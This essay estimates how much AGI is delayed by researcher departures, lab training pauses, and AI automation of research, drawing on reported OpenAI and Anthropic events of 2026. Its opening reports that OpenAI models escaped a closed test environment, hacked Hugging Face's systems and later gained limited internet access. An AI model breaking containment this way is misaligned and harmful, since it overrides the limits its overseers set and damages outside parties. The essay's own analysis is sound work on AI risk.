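OpenAI partly stopped work in the summer of 2026. During an internal test in July, its models escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then restricted some of its reinforcement learning (RL), the stage in which models learn by trial and error to score well on tasks. In August it also restricted the Astra model because it might be dangerously good at hacking. The table combines dates from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* and Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

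| What OpenAI stopped | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| The container service that ran software for training | From 20 July; some training resumed later under tighter security |
| RL on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| The largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August |
| Astra work that did not meet new security rules | From 7 August; much of it was still waiting on 18 August |
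| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Training of the most capable models, after a model gained limited internet access in September | Until 1 October |

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that smaller training runs, other research and products for customers continued during the pause. OpenAI moved chips from Astra to other work. According to 凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026), the number of chips for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent in the week after 7 August, while other models received 17.2 per cent more, which offset about 85 per cent of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the chips in the comparison, and that the total fell by about 2 per cent.

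OpenAI says its security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and there is little reason to doubt it. When a company moves chips from its best model to a weaker one, they still run experiments, but probably less valuable ones. But this slowed research much less than stopping the whole lab for two weeks would have.

OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, didn't take the opportunity to pull ahead. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it rolled back that promise in February 2026. One of its arguments for doing so concerned what happens when a single developer pauses. In mid-August, Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks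 later, it disclosed that it had paused some training. It did so for several weeks because of two incidents with its own models, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

The two pauses are weak evidence of how a rival behaves when one lab stops alone. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents at about the same time and were under pressure from employees and the public. Because Anthropic paused too, OpenAI had less reason to fear losing its position, although Google, Meta and the Chinese labs could still have gained ground.

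A delay is hard to find in the public record. 爱范儿 noted on 27 August that neither company had released a new frontier model for nearly two months, but Astra came out a week later. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says OpenAI's releases had fallen behind the pace of its rivals. OpenAI confirms that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it had not announced a release date, so outsiders can't calculate how long the delay was. The large run that restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so any time lost there would affect later models.

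Not all research inside OpenAI seems to have slowed. Willison (2026) pointed to an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from about $150 in July to roughly $600 in late August. He guesses that the increase began when staff gained access to Astra. The increase suggests that many researchers had plenty to do while parts of training were paused, though more spending on agents doesn't necessarily produce more progress.

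Under the earliest-of-several model, the effect on AGI was probably small. If the restrictions cost OpenAI a full week of progress and it has a 40 per cent chance of being first, they delay AGI by a little under three days on average. Both companies paused, so the combined effect could be larger. If each lost a week and there is an 80 per cent chance that one of them will be first, the average delay is between five and six days, assuming that every other lab is more than a week behind.

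The new precautions could delay OpenAI more than the pause did. The company estimates that monitoring an activity increases the computing power needed by about 20 per cent. If this applied to every experiment, the same chips could run about 17 per cent fewer experiments. With the compute elasticity of 0.4 from the AI Futures Project's settings, research effort would fall by 7 per cent, and OpenAI would lose about 1.7 months over four years. The real loss should be smaller, because OpenAI doesn't monitor all its research computing this way, and fewer accidents during experiments may save some time.

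A pause can also keep researchers from leaving. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause. If he is right, keeping them made up for some of the work the company lost by pausing.

Anthropic has since announced a further delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027 because of safety and security concerns. If this puts the start back by two months, AGI could come up to two months later, but only if Anthropic would otherwise have reached it at least two months before anyone else and its staff can't use the time to prepare a better training run.

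## Whether a delay today becomes a delay in AGI's arrival

If the leading lab starts a training run two months late, it may still reach AGI on the original date or more than two months after it. Pass-through, the last factor in the chain, measures how much later AGI arrives for each month of delay today.

The estimate of one hour for an average researcher assumes a pass-through of one, meaning that each hour of delay today delays AGI by an hour. The true pass-through depends on what else AGI's arrival depends on, and on whether slower progress drives away money and people.

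### Near zero, about one, or higher

Suppose AGI needs a new training method, which will be ready on 1 July 2029, and a data centre, which will open on 1 January 2030. If a resignation holds up the method by four months, the lab still has it before the data centre opens. AGI arrives on the same date and pass-through is zero. If the method is nine months late, the data centre stands idle for three months and pass-through is a third. When AGI needs several things, it arrives with the last of them:

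arrival = max(date of the method, date of the data centre, …)

Nobody knows beforehand which requirement for AGI will be met last. If a method has a 30 per cent chance of being last, a short delay to it delays AGI, on average, by 30 per cent of that time.

A delay today delays AGI by about the same amount when every later step has to wait for the delayed one. Suppose four generations of models separate today from AGI, each takes a year, and each lab needs one generation to build the next. If the first is a week late, the other three start a week late, and AGI arrives a week late.

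A delay today can become a longer delay in AGI's arrival when progress brings in money, talent or better research tools. Suppose half of progress comes from algorithms and half from chips, and a setback leaves algorithmic research two weeks behind. If chips keep arriving on schedule, the best models are only about one week behind. But investors pay for chips partly because of what the models can do, so weaker models may lead to later chip orders. If chips also fall two weeks behind, the models' delay grows from one week to two.

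This effect has a limit. In the example of 5,000 researchers, one person's absence slows algorithmic progress by 0.006 per cent and overall progress by half that, which gives the one-hour delay. If the growth of computing power also slowed by 0.006 per cent, the delay would be 2.1 hours. It would be longer only if investment slowed more than the research that investors respond to.

A short delay might cause a longer one if it makes a result miss a deadline. If a company decides once a year how many chips to order, a result that comes two months late could delay the order by a year. But there is only a one in six chance that the decision falls within those two months, so the average delay to the order is still two months.

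### Testing the claim that small early gains grow

Conjecture illustrated its argument against speeding up AI with a graph of two exponential curves. One gets a small early boost and reaches "lethal" AGI much sooner than the other. In the caption, Conjecture attributed the difference to exponential growth.

To check this, let C be effective compute, growing at a constant rate g from its present level C₀. AGI arrives when C reaches some level C*:

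C(t) = C₀e^(gt), so T = ln(C* / C₀) / g

Now multiply today's level by a factor c. The new waiting time is

ln(C* / cC₀) / g = T − ln(c) / g

The gain brings AGI forward by ln(c)/g, which doesn't depend on T. If algorithmic efficiency and training compute both triple every year, effective compute grows ninefold and g is about 2.2. A 1 per cent gain then brings AGI forward by 40 hours, and a doubling by a little under four months, whether AGI is two years away or twenty.

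In a comment on Conjecture's post, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind, objected that the "small" boost in the post's graph equals a third to a half of the time left until catastrophe. Another commenter explained that if a jump in progress brings AGI in 10 years instead of 15, the jump must equal five years of work by the whole field.

Conjecture replied that the graph was only meant to remind people that effects compound, and gave an example. If a discovery brings in an extra $2 billion of investment and this grows by 20 per cent a year, it will be worth far more than $2 billion in ten years. That is true, since it will be worth $12.4 billion. But if the field was already investing $100 billion and that grows at the same rate, it will reach $619 billion. Both at the start and ten years later, the extra money is 2 per cent of the total and puts the field about 40 days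 ahead.

The same formula limits what a very large cut can achieve. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (Karnofsky, 2023) quotes a comment by Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of AI. He argues that if effective compute grows at least fourfold a year, a developer with a sixteenth of the resources can produce the same danger within one to two years. By contrast, he says, campaigners cut the use of nuclear power and genetically modified crops by more than half, and the countries that kept using them didn't take over the world's food or energy-intensive industry. He still thinks a few extra months could be worth having.

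Early gains do matter more under hyperbolic growth, a possibility one of the commenters raised. Here the growth rate itself rises as the field advances. In the simplest version,

dC/dt = kC², so the time remaining is R ≈ 1 / (kC)

as long as AGI needs far more effective compute than the field has today. A fractional gain h changes the time remaining to R / (1 + h), which for a small h cuts it by about the fraction h. The table shows how much sooner AGI arrives after a gain of 1 per cent.

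| Time left until AGI | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 40 hours | 36 days |
| 4 years | 40 hours | 14 days |
| 1 year | 40 hours | 3.6 days |

So if growth were hyperbolic, Conjecture's conclusion would be right for a gain of a given percentage. But the same percentage gain is also harder to make early on. With ten years left, the hyperbolic field is growing at only 10 per cent a year, so it needs about 36 days to gain 1 per cent. Under either kind of growth, a researcher who supplies a day's worth of the field's progress brings AGI one day closer.

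If the speed of progress depends only on how far the field has got, a field that loses a day now reaches every later point a day late. Shah gave the same rule for exponential growth, where the delay is estimated as the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress now as the researcher or lab.

### If ChatGPT had come out later

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. A forum commenter replying to Karnofsky's post guessed that Anthropic had brought AGI three to five months closer, mainly by speeding up these two releases.

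Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, answered that it was a big leap from a product coming out some months early to transformative AI arriving early by the same amount. (Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, which may not be the same threshold as AGI.) The commenter replied that the number of months was, if anything, a lower bound, because ChatGPT's early release, unlike an ordinary product's, also brought forward investment, demand for chips, new talent and the use of AI to improve AI.

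The LessWrong user simeon_c later made a similar claim about Anthropic's Claude 3. simeon_c guessed that it would bring OpenAI's next models forward by about three months and, more tentatively, that it would bring AGI forward by more than that, because each release speeds up development.

We can test this with a simple model. Suppose a release raises the speed of progress from 1 to v for good. If the release comes out a time d later, the field misses (v − 1) × d of progress and makes it up at speed v, so

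delay in AGI = d × (1 − 1/v)

If ChatGPT made all later progress 20 per cent faster, holding it back for the three and a half months until GPT-4 would have delayed AGI by 17 days. If ChatGPT doubled the speed of progress, the delay would have been 52 days. However large the boost, AGI is delayed by less than the release was. So the commenter's lower bound is an upper bound, unless the delay would have made investors miss their chance altogether, for example because a recession began.

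Karnofsky gave several reasons to expect a much smaller effect. OpenAI's researchers would have kept improving their models while ChatGPT's release was delayed. He also expected the companies already in the field to matter far more than newcomers, and they had enough money to work at close to full speed for those few months.

Karnofsky then described two ways investors might behave. In the first, ChatGPT created as much excitement as investors could act on, and money and talent then moved into AI as fast as they could. A three-month delay to ChatGPT would have delayed that investment by three months. In the second, investment depended on the best AI that people could see. GPT-4 would then have been just as impressive in March 2023 without ChatGPT, and would have attracted most of the same money. Karnofsky guessed that the truth was somewhere in between, partly because investment follows revenue,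 which depends on both how much time has passed and how good the AI is.

Policymakers also noticed AI sooner because of ChatGPT. Karnofsky thought regulation might follow public excitement more closely than research does, so a later release would have delayed regulation too. Suppose ChatGPT made progress 20 per cent faster but also led to a law that makes it 10 per cent slower. If an early release brings both forward by three months, the law cancels more than half of the speed-up. Anyone who expects strong regulation should therefore expect a lower pass-through, possibly a negative one.

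The best estimates of ChatGPT's effect come from a separate argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on this technique at OpenAI. A critic replied that RLHF had made ChatGPT possible, and that ChatGPT had attracted about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The critic put total investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the increase was 2 to 5 per cent.

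Christiano accepted an increase of that size and guessed that it would bring AGI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. The exponential formula gives a similar result. If investment doubles every year, 2 to 5 per cent more puts spending 10 to 26 days ahead. Overall, he estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, mainly because the critic expected the extra money to go to companies aiming directly at AGI, where each dollar was thought to have three to five times the effect.

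If GPT-4 would have had the same effect on investors in March that ChatGPT had in November, Christiano's range implies that ChatGPT made progress 7 to 37 per cent faster between the two releases. On the same assumption, the critic's eight weeks would mean ChatGPT more than doubled the speed of progress, and sixteen weeks is not possible because the releases were less than sixteen weeks apart. A few weeks therefore seems about right. That is a very large effect for one product, but much less than the three to five months in the original exchange.

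Karnofsky added that in mid-2022 he had worried much more about the harm of adding another careful lab to the race. By 2023, with ChatGPT released, he thought another lab would speed things up much less. The harm seemed to him to have kept falling since, though he remained ambivalent. This change of view makes sense, since ChatGPT had already shown investors that chatbots are popular, and a later lab could not reveal that again. But he also had a personal interest in the question. The *Playbook* discloses that his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic and owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

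By July 2025 Karnofsky worked at Anthropic. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, he said that if Anthropic slowed down, rivals who didn't care about the risks would welcome it, because it would improve their chances of winning and help them recruit. If he is right, much of the money and talent that Anthropic gave up would stay in the field, so little of this kind of slowdown would become a delay in AGI's arrival.

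### Progress that comes back later

Christiano, who worked on RLHF, is also one of the few researchers to have estimated his own effect on AGI's arrival date. He guesses "wildly" that he was among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI between 2017 and 2020, but not the top ten. He thinks he made progress a few tenths of a per cent faster and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. A few tenths of a per cent of four years is three to six days, so his guess implies a pass-through of about one.

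His argument about RLHF in general implies a lower figure. It depends on an overhang, a gap between what existing technology could do and what people have made it do so far. Without RLHF, he argues, people would have underestimated language models for longer. Progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake.

Christiano also argues that if companies hold back their spending on training, they can increase it very quickly later. He would rather see transformative AI come from a $10 billion training run than from a $1 billion one. A company that can afford the larger run but has only paid for the smaller one could suddenly multiply its training compute by ten, which would normally take about a year and a half. He expects effects like these to cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI by avoiding RLHF. This argument about spending was stronger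 in 2023 than it is now, because companies that already spend tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres have less room for a tenfold increase.

Conjecture replied that there is no clear difference between closing an overhang and discovering new capabilities. A lab that gets everything it can out of today's models learns how to make the next ones more powerful, and nobody can tell beforehand which capabilities are safe. A commenter on the post said that closing an overhang early does no harm only if it is almost certain to close anyway and doing so doesn't lead to further investment or new ideas. ChatGPT failed the second condition because it showed people what language models could already do, and investors responded with more money.

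The danger of sudden jumps doesn't justify going as fast as possible either. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a critique of the company's strategy, makes this point about the related claim that gradual releases give society time to adapt. A company that believed this would release one model, wait until society and safety researchers had adapted to it, and then release the next. OpenAI instead released ChatGPT in November and helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February.

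Another commenter on Conjecture's post, who defended the overhang argument, estimated that if AI looked a year more advanced today, AGI would come only about half a year sooner. Companies would still need time to increase their spending, make better chips, train people and build products. That is a pass-through of 0.5, which would turn the one-hour delay into half an hour.

The same commenter imagined that somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010, ten years early, and suggested that the field might then have reached its early 2023 level in about 2018, five years early. The ratio is again one half, but it comes from the same person's intuition, so it isn't separate evidence.

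A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies technological progress, responded with data. The group had compared two accounts of how technologies improve. In the first, an underlying trend sets the pace, and a large advance today is weak evidence about what will happen later. In the second, advances occur at random and add up, so a large advance brings every later milestone closer. In the technologies the group examined, including AI, a large advance didn't seem to change the percentage rate of progress afterwards. This favours a pass-through near one, because the overhang argument predicts slower progress after a large advance. But the researcher called the work very preliminary, with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics.

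Pass-through probably depends on what the field has lost. A lab can add a missing training technique within months, which is why the commenter who estimated 0.5 thought the field was especially likely to catch up quickly on RLHF and chain-of-thought prompting. A data centre that nobody started building takes years to replace, as the simulated halt in chip growth showed. So 0.5 seems a reasonable guess for a researcher who mainly makes small improvements in technique, but a figure closer to one makes more sense for someone who trains other researchers or persuades a company to build more data centres.

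### What a short delay is worth

The commenter who estimated 0.5 also argued that a real delay can have no value. Suppose the field loses a year of progress now, then makes up half of it in a rush just before AGI. AGI arrives six months later, but the period when researchers can study nearly dangerous systems is six months shorter. If a year in that period is worth twice as much for safety as a year today, the gain and the loss cancel. The commenter believed that most current safety work is less than a tenth as valuable as work done close to the danger.

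Nate Soares of MIRI disagrees, because he thinks safety research needs many successive years. He gives a simplified example in which making AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people work on at the same time. The other 100 are four projects that each take 25 years, however many people join.

If AGI is 26 years away, all four projects can finish with a year to spare. If someone brings AGI two years closer, none finishes, even if that person's work also completes the other 900 years of research. Soares compares the long projects to general relativity, which he doubts anyone could have produced without years of concentrated thought. He adds that a field sometimes has to train a new generation in flawed ideas before anybody can see what is wrong with them.

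The value of an hour's delay differs greatly between these two views of research. Suppose 1,000 people each work on safety for 40 hours a week. If their work divides up easily, an extra hour before AGI gives them about 240 more working hours in total, or six weeks of one person's work. A capabilities researcher who leaves and spends four years on safety contributes more than 30 times as much. On this view, the researcher's next job matters far more than the delay.

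Soares can't replace successive years of work by hiring more people, so time is more valuable to him. Even so, the one hour that a resignation adds is unlikely to determine whether a 25-year project finishes before AGI arrives. If the gap between the project's completion and AGI's arrival is equally likely to fall anywhere within a ten-year range, the extra hour raises the chance of finishing in time by about one in 88,000. A five-week delay would raise that chance by 1 percentage point.

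Soares thinks safety research needs successive years of work, while capabilities research is easier to divide among people. The commenter who defended the overhang argument disputed this, saying Soares had given little evidence for it. If Soares is right about both kinds of research, a delay is more valuable but harder to cause, because other capabilities researchers can more easily do the work of anyone who leaves.

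## How AI that does AI research changes a person's weight

The calculation so far assumes that people do all the research. As of 2026, AI systems also write code and run experiments at the leading labs. A researcher's departure might matter less because these systems keep working, but it might matter as much as ever if they still depend on people for direction.

### AI workers as substitutes or assistants

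Whitfill and Wu, who estimated how well computing power can replace researchers, also wrote an equation for research labour once an AI system can do a researcher's whole job:

L = H + AK / c

H is the number of human researchers, A is algorithmic efficiency, K is the computing power available for running finished models, and c is the computing power needed to run one AI worker. AK / c is therefore the number of AI workers. It grows when a lab buys more chips or finds better algorithms.

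Suppose the field has 5,000 people and AI that does the work of another 20,000 researchers. AI then supplies 80 per cent of effective labour, and each person's share falls from one part in 5,000 to one in 25,000. With the example's other inputs unchanged, an average researcher's departure delays AGI by 13 minutes instead of 63. The researcher is also easier to replace, because a lab that has the chips can start another AI worker the same day.

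This equation assumes that an AI worker can do everything a person can. Whitfill and Wu make that assumption about a future system, not about the coding agents of 2026. If only people can choose problems or judge results, adding AI workers won't get those jobs done. A lab whose output has risen fivefold may have the equivalent of four AI researchers for each person, or it may have people who each get five times as much done by directing agents. The delay depends on whether somebody else can direct a leaver's agents equally well.

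Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models both possibilities. Research consists of many tasks, and AI can do a share α of them, while people can do them all. With L now standing for people alone, and X for AI labour measured in researchers, the amount of research is

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) if α is below X / (L + X)

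R = L + X if α is higher

Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, so doing more of one task only partly makes up for neglecting another. The table applies the model to a field with four units of AI labour for each person.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Research lost if 1 per cent of people leave | Delay if one average researcher leaves |
|---|---|---|
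| None | 1 per cent | 63 minutes |
| 26 per cent | 0.93 per cent | 59 minutes |
| 50 per cent | 0.71 per cent | 45 minutes |
| 80 per cent or more | 0.2 per cent | 13 minutes |

When AI can do a quarter of the tasks, people remain almost as important as they were before, however many AI workers there are. Even unlimited AI labour would barely double research, because people would still have to do the remaining tasks. When AI can do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour would multiply research by about six.

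The delay in the table never exceeds 63 minutes, even though people who direct agents get more done. If every researcher becomes five times as productive, one departure removes five times as much research, but the whole field is also doing five times as much. Each person still supplies 1/5,000 of the research, so the departure causes no more delay than before.

A researcher's departure delays AGI more if automation leaves the important work to fewer people. Suppose agents do everything except choose research directions, which is the job of 500 of the 5,000 researchers. If choosing directions is the bottleneck, each of the 500 supplies a five-hundredth of the scarce labour, and losing one delays AGI by 10.5 hours. The other 4,500 could leave with almost no effect. Tadepalli makes a related point about standard growth models, which imply that enough first-year computer science students could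 do better AI research than Alec Radford, GPT's lead author. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

Company rules can also keep a lab dependent on people. If a lab requires a person to approve every code change, losing reviewers slows it down even when an AI system could do the reviews.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

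According to Tadepalli, the company divided this work into 378 categories, weighted each by how much time staff spend on it, and rated how automated each was. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. Outsiders can't check them, because the company published neither the list of tasks nor the individual scores. The weights could also hide some automation, because staff spend less time on a task once Claude takes it over, so the task may count for less in the next estimate.

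Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat until 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked on their own for longer.

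Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When code takes less effort to write, people write it for tasks that weren't worth doing before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't bring AGI four working years closer, because the company would probably never have assigned anyone that much work on them. More code also doesn't shorten a month-long training run.

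Still, the increase is too large to dismiss. A researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers (Kwa 2026). Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the calculation, which assumes that each line of code is as good as those written before 2025.

Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the Claude Mythos Preview model as without any AI, though Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. There is good reason for caution about such surveys, since METR's (2026) review of an earlier Anthropic risk report found that the staff survey in it provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

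The best evidence on the pace of research comes from the models' performance. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI assistance tentatively accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other labs' models.

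Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In August it had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. A doubling is therefore plausible for Anthropic, but there is less evidence for the field as a whole.

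To estimate a person's share from this, we need to know how much extra labour would produce the same acceleration. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that overall progress would double if everyone worked about five times as fast. Redwood understands the AI Futures Project's model to require people to work about eight times as fast for the same doubling.

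By METR's figures, Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, and would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast without AI assistance. AI therefore multiplies its speed by about 1.7. Achieving the same speedup with more labour would take three to five times as much, depending on which of the two conversion rates is used. If AI workers simply substitute for people, they already supply 70 to 80 per cent of Anthropic's effective labour. In a field of 5,000 people with the same mix of human and AI labour, one person's departure would delay AGI by 14 to 19 minutes.

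That result could easily be wrong, because it combines a tentative measurement with a guess about labour. It also assumes that AI substitutes for researchers. If the same acceleration comes from people directing agents that still need human direction, the delay stays closer to an hour.

### What the models can do without direction

The evidence on what models can do alone is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Trehan and Chopra that examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses both in choosing what to try and in carrying it out. In AI companies' own tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems.

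Four attempts can't represent all of AI research, but these weaknesses suggest that AI workers can't replace every researcher. If a researcher who leaves was unusually good at choosing what to try, extra agents might not make up for the loss, even with plenty of chips.

Models do much better when somebody else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing a fixed set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

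Anthropic has also tested agents on the open research question of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two people spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

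Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic selected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had pursued an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude model that knew how the session had ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the person's 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. This is progress, but because the test used only moments when the person had gone wrong, it doesn't show that models generally choose better than researchers.

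Anthropic accepts that people are still better than AI at choosing problems and deciding which results to trust. But it argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling a system up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, the people doing this routine work are becoming easier to replace, even if no model can invent the next transformer.

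### When progress starts to sustain itself

Better AI makes researchers more productive, and their work then makes AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would be strong enough to accelerate progress without any more people or chips. Their condition is a product of three numbers:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

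They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The return to research is the ratio λ / (1 − φ) from Jones's growth model, which they set at 1. The last number is 6.5, which means that one more point requires algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient. The condition becomes

1 × gain in research effort × 6.5 > 1, so the gain must be at least 15 per cent per point

Because ideas get harder to find, after a 15 per cent improvement in efficiency the field needs about 15 per cent more research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. Progress continues at the same rate if the better model supplies exactly that much extra effort, and accelerates if it supplies more.

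To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If researchers became four times as productive over that period, as the staff poll suggests, the gain was 9 per cent per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. If productivity only doubled, the gain was about 4 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a ninefold increase in productivity.

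These are averages, and the latest models have probably added more per point than earlier ones. The 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain, since it depends on rough estimates of how fast algorithms and research effort have grown. And a lab can double its speed without reaching the threshold, because in practice it keeps adding people and chips.

Tadepalli gives two conditions for the loop. AI has to take over human-only tasks quickly enough, and each chip has to do more and more research on the tasks AI can already perform. If AI comes to need much less compute per task but can't take over the remaining tasks, the work left to people eventually limits progress. If it takes over more tasks but still needs as much compute for each one, a fixed supply of chips has to cover more work.

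Each condition holds if its return is above 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations that varied the inputs, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and a lack of it could stop the acceleration even if both conditions hold.

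The number of human researchers doesn't appear in either condition, so in this model withdrawals can postpone a self-sustaining acceleration but can't prevent it, even if half of all researchers leave. Preventing it would require changing how much efficiency each round of research produces, and having fewer researchers doesn't change that.

Suppose AGI is four years away, the field crosses the threshold after three, and people do all the research before the threshold and a fifth of it afterwards. A researcher who leaves today delays the crossing by 47 minutes. If progress after the threshold depends only on how far the field has got, AGI also arrives 47 minutes late, even though progress is faster by then. The researcher's absence in the last year adds another three minutes.

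A researcher who leaves on the day of the crossing delays AGI by only those three minutes, because less time remains and AI does most of the research. A missing idea also causes less delay once progress is fast. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency equals about 40 hours of progress at the earlier rate, but only four hours when the field moves ten times as fast.

### Is the chance to slow AI by leaving running out?

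If AI is taking over research, people who hope to slow progress by leaving may not have long to do so. Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic's policy sets the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much. The company has said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its Anthropic assessment, thinks it already has.

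If AGI is one year away, an average researcher who leaves today delays it by 16 minutes when people still do all the research, and by three minutes when they do a fifth of it. A one-year forecast therefore implies that leaving has much less effect on timing than in the four-year example.

But measurements differ on how fast AI is taking over research work from people. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that with each doubling, AI automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. At that rate, the share of work that only people can do would shrink by 92 per cent in a year.

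Anthropic's figures suggest that people will matter for longer than the time horizon alone implies. The share of its research that Claude did not lead fell from over 99 per cent in February 2026 to 74 per cent in August. If that share keeps shrinking at the same proportional rate, it will be about 41 per cent in August 2027, whereas at Tadepalli's rate it would fall to 6 per cent. The two measures differ, since a lab may not hand over every task that AI can do, and both rates could change.

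The answer also depends on the person's job. The claim that time is running out is most convincing for people who mainly write code or run experiments that others designed. Agents already do much of this work, and colleagues can direct the agents of anyone who leaves. But models are worse at choosing what to try than at carrying it out. As agents make execution easier, researchers who make these choices could account for a larger share of the scarce work, so their departure might matter more for a time before it matters less.

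Automation doesn't weaken every effect of a researcher leaving. The effect of a public warning, for example, depends on who gives it and who listens, not on how much code the researcher would have written.

An average researcher also loses little delay by waiting to leave. In the example with three years before the threshold, leaving today delays AGI by about 50 minutes in total, while leaving a year from now delays it by about 35 minutes.

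## When many researchers withdraw together

In the basic example, one average researcher who leaves a field of 5,000 delays AGI by 63 minutes. With the same inputs, half the field leaving would delay it by about five months. That is longer than 2,500 times 63 minutes, which is a little over three and a half months, because each departure adds more delay than the one before.

The formula behind the 63 minutes is only accurate for small groups. For larger ones, let the speed of algorithmic progress be proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power ε. If a fraction δ of them leaves, then

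delay = T / (1 − s + s(1 − δ)^ε) − T

where T is the number of years to AGI and s is the share of progress that comes from algorithms. The table uses the example's values of four years, 0.5 and 0.3.

| Researchers who leave | Slowdown in algorithmic progress | Delay to AGI | Average delay per leaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 0.006 per cent | 63 minutes | 63 minutes |
| 10 per cent | 3 per cent | 23 days | 66 minutes |
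| 50 per cent | 19 per cent | 5 months | 87 minutes |
| 90 per cent | 50 per cent | 16 months | 2.6 hours |

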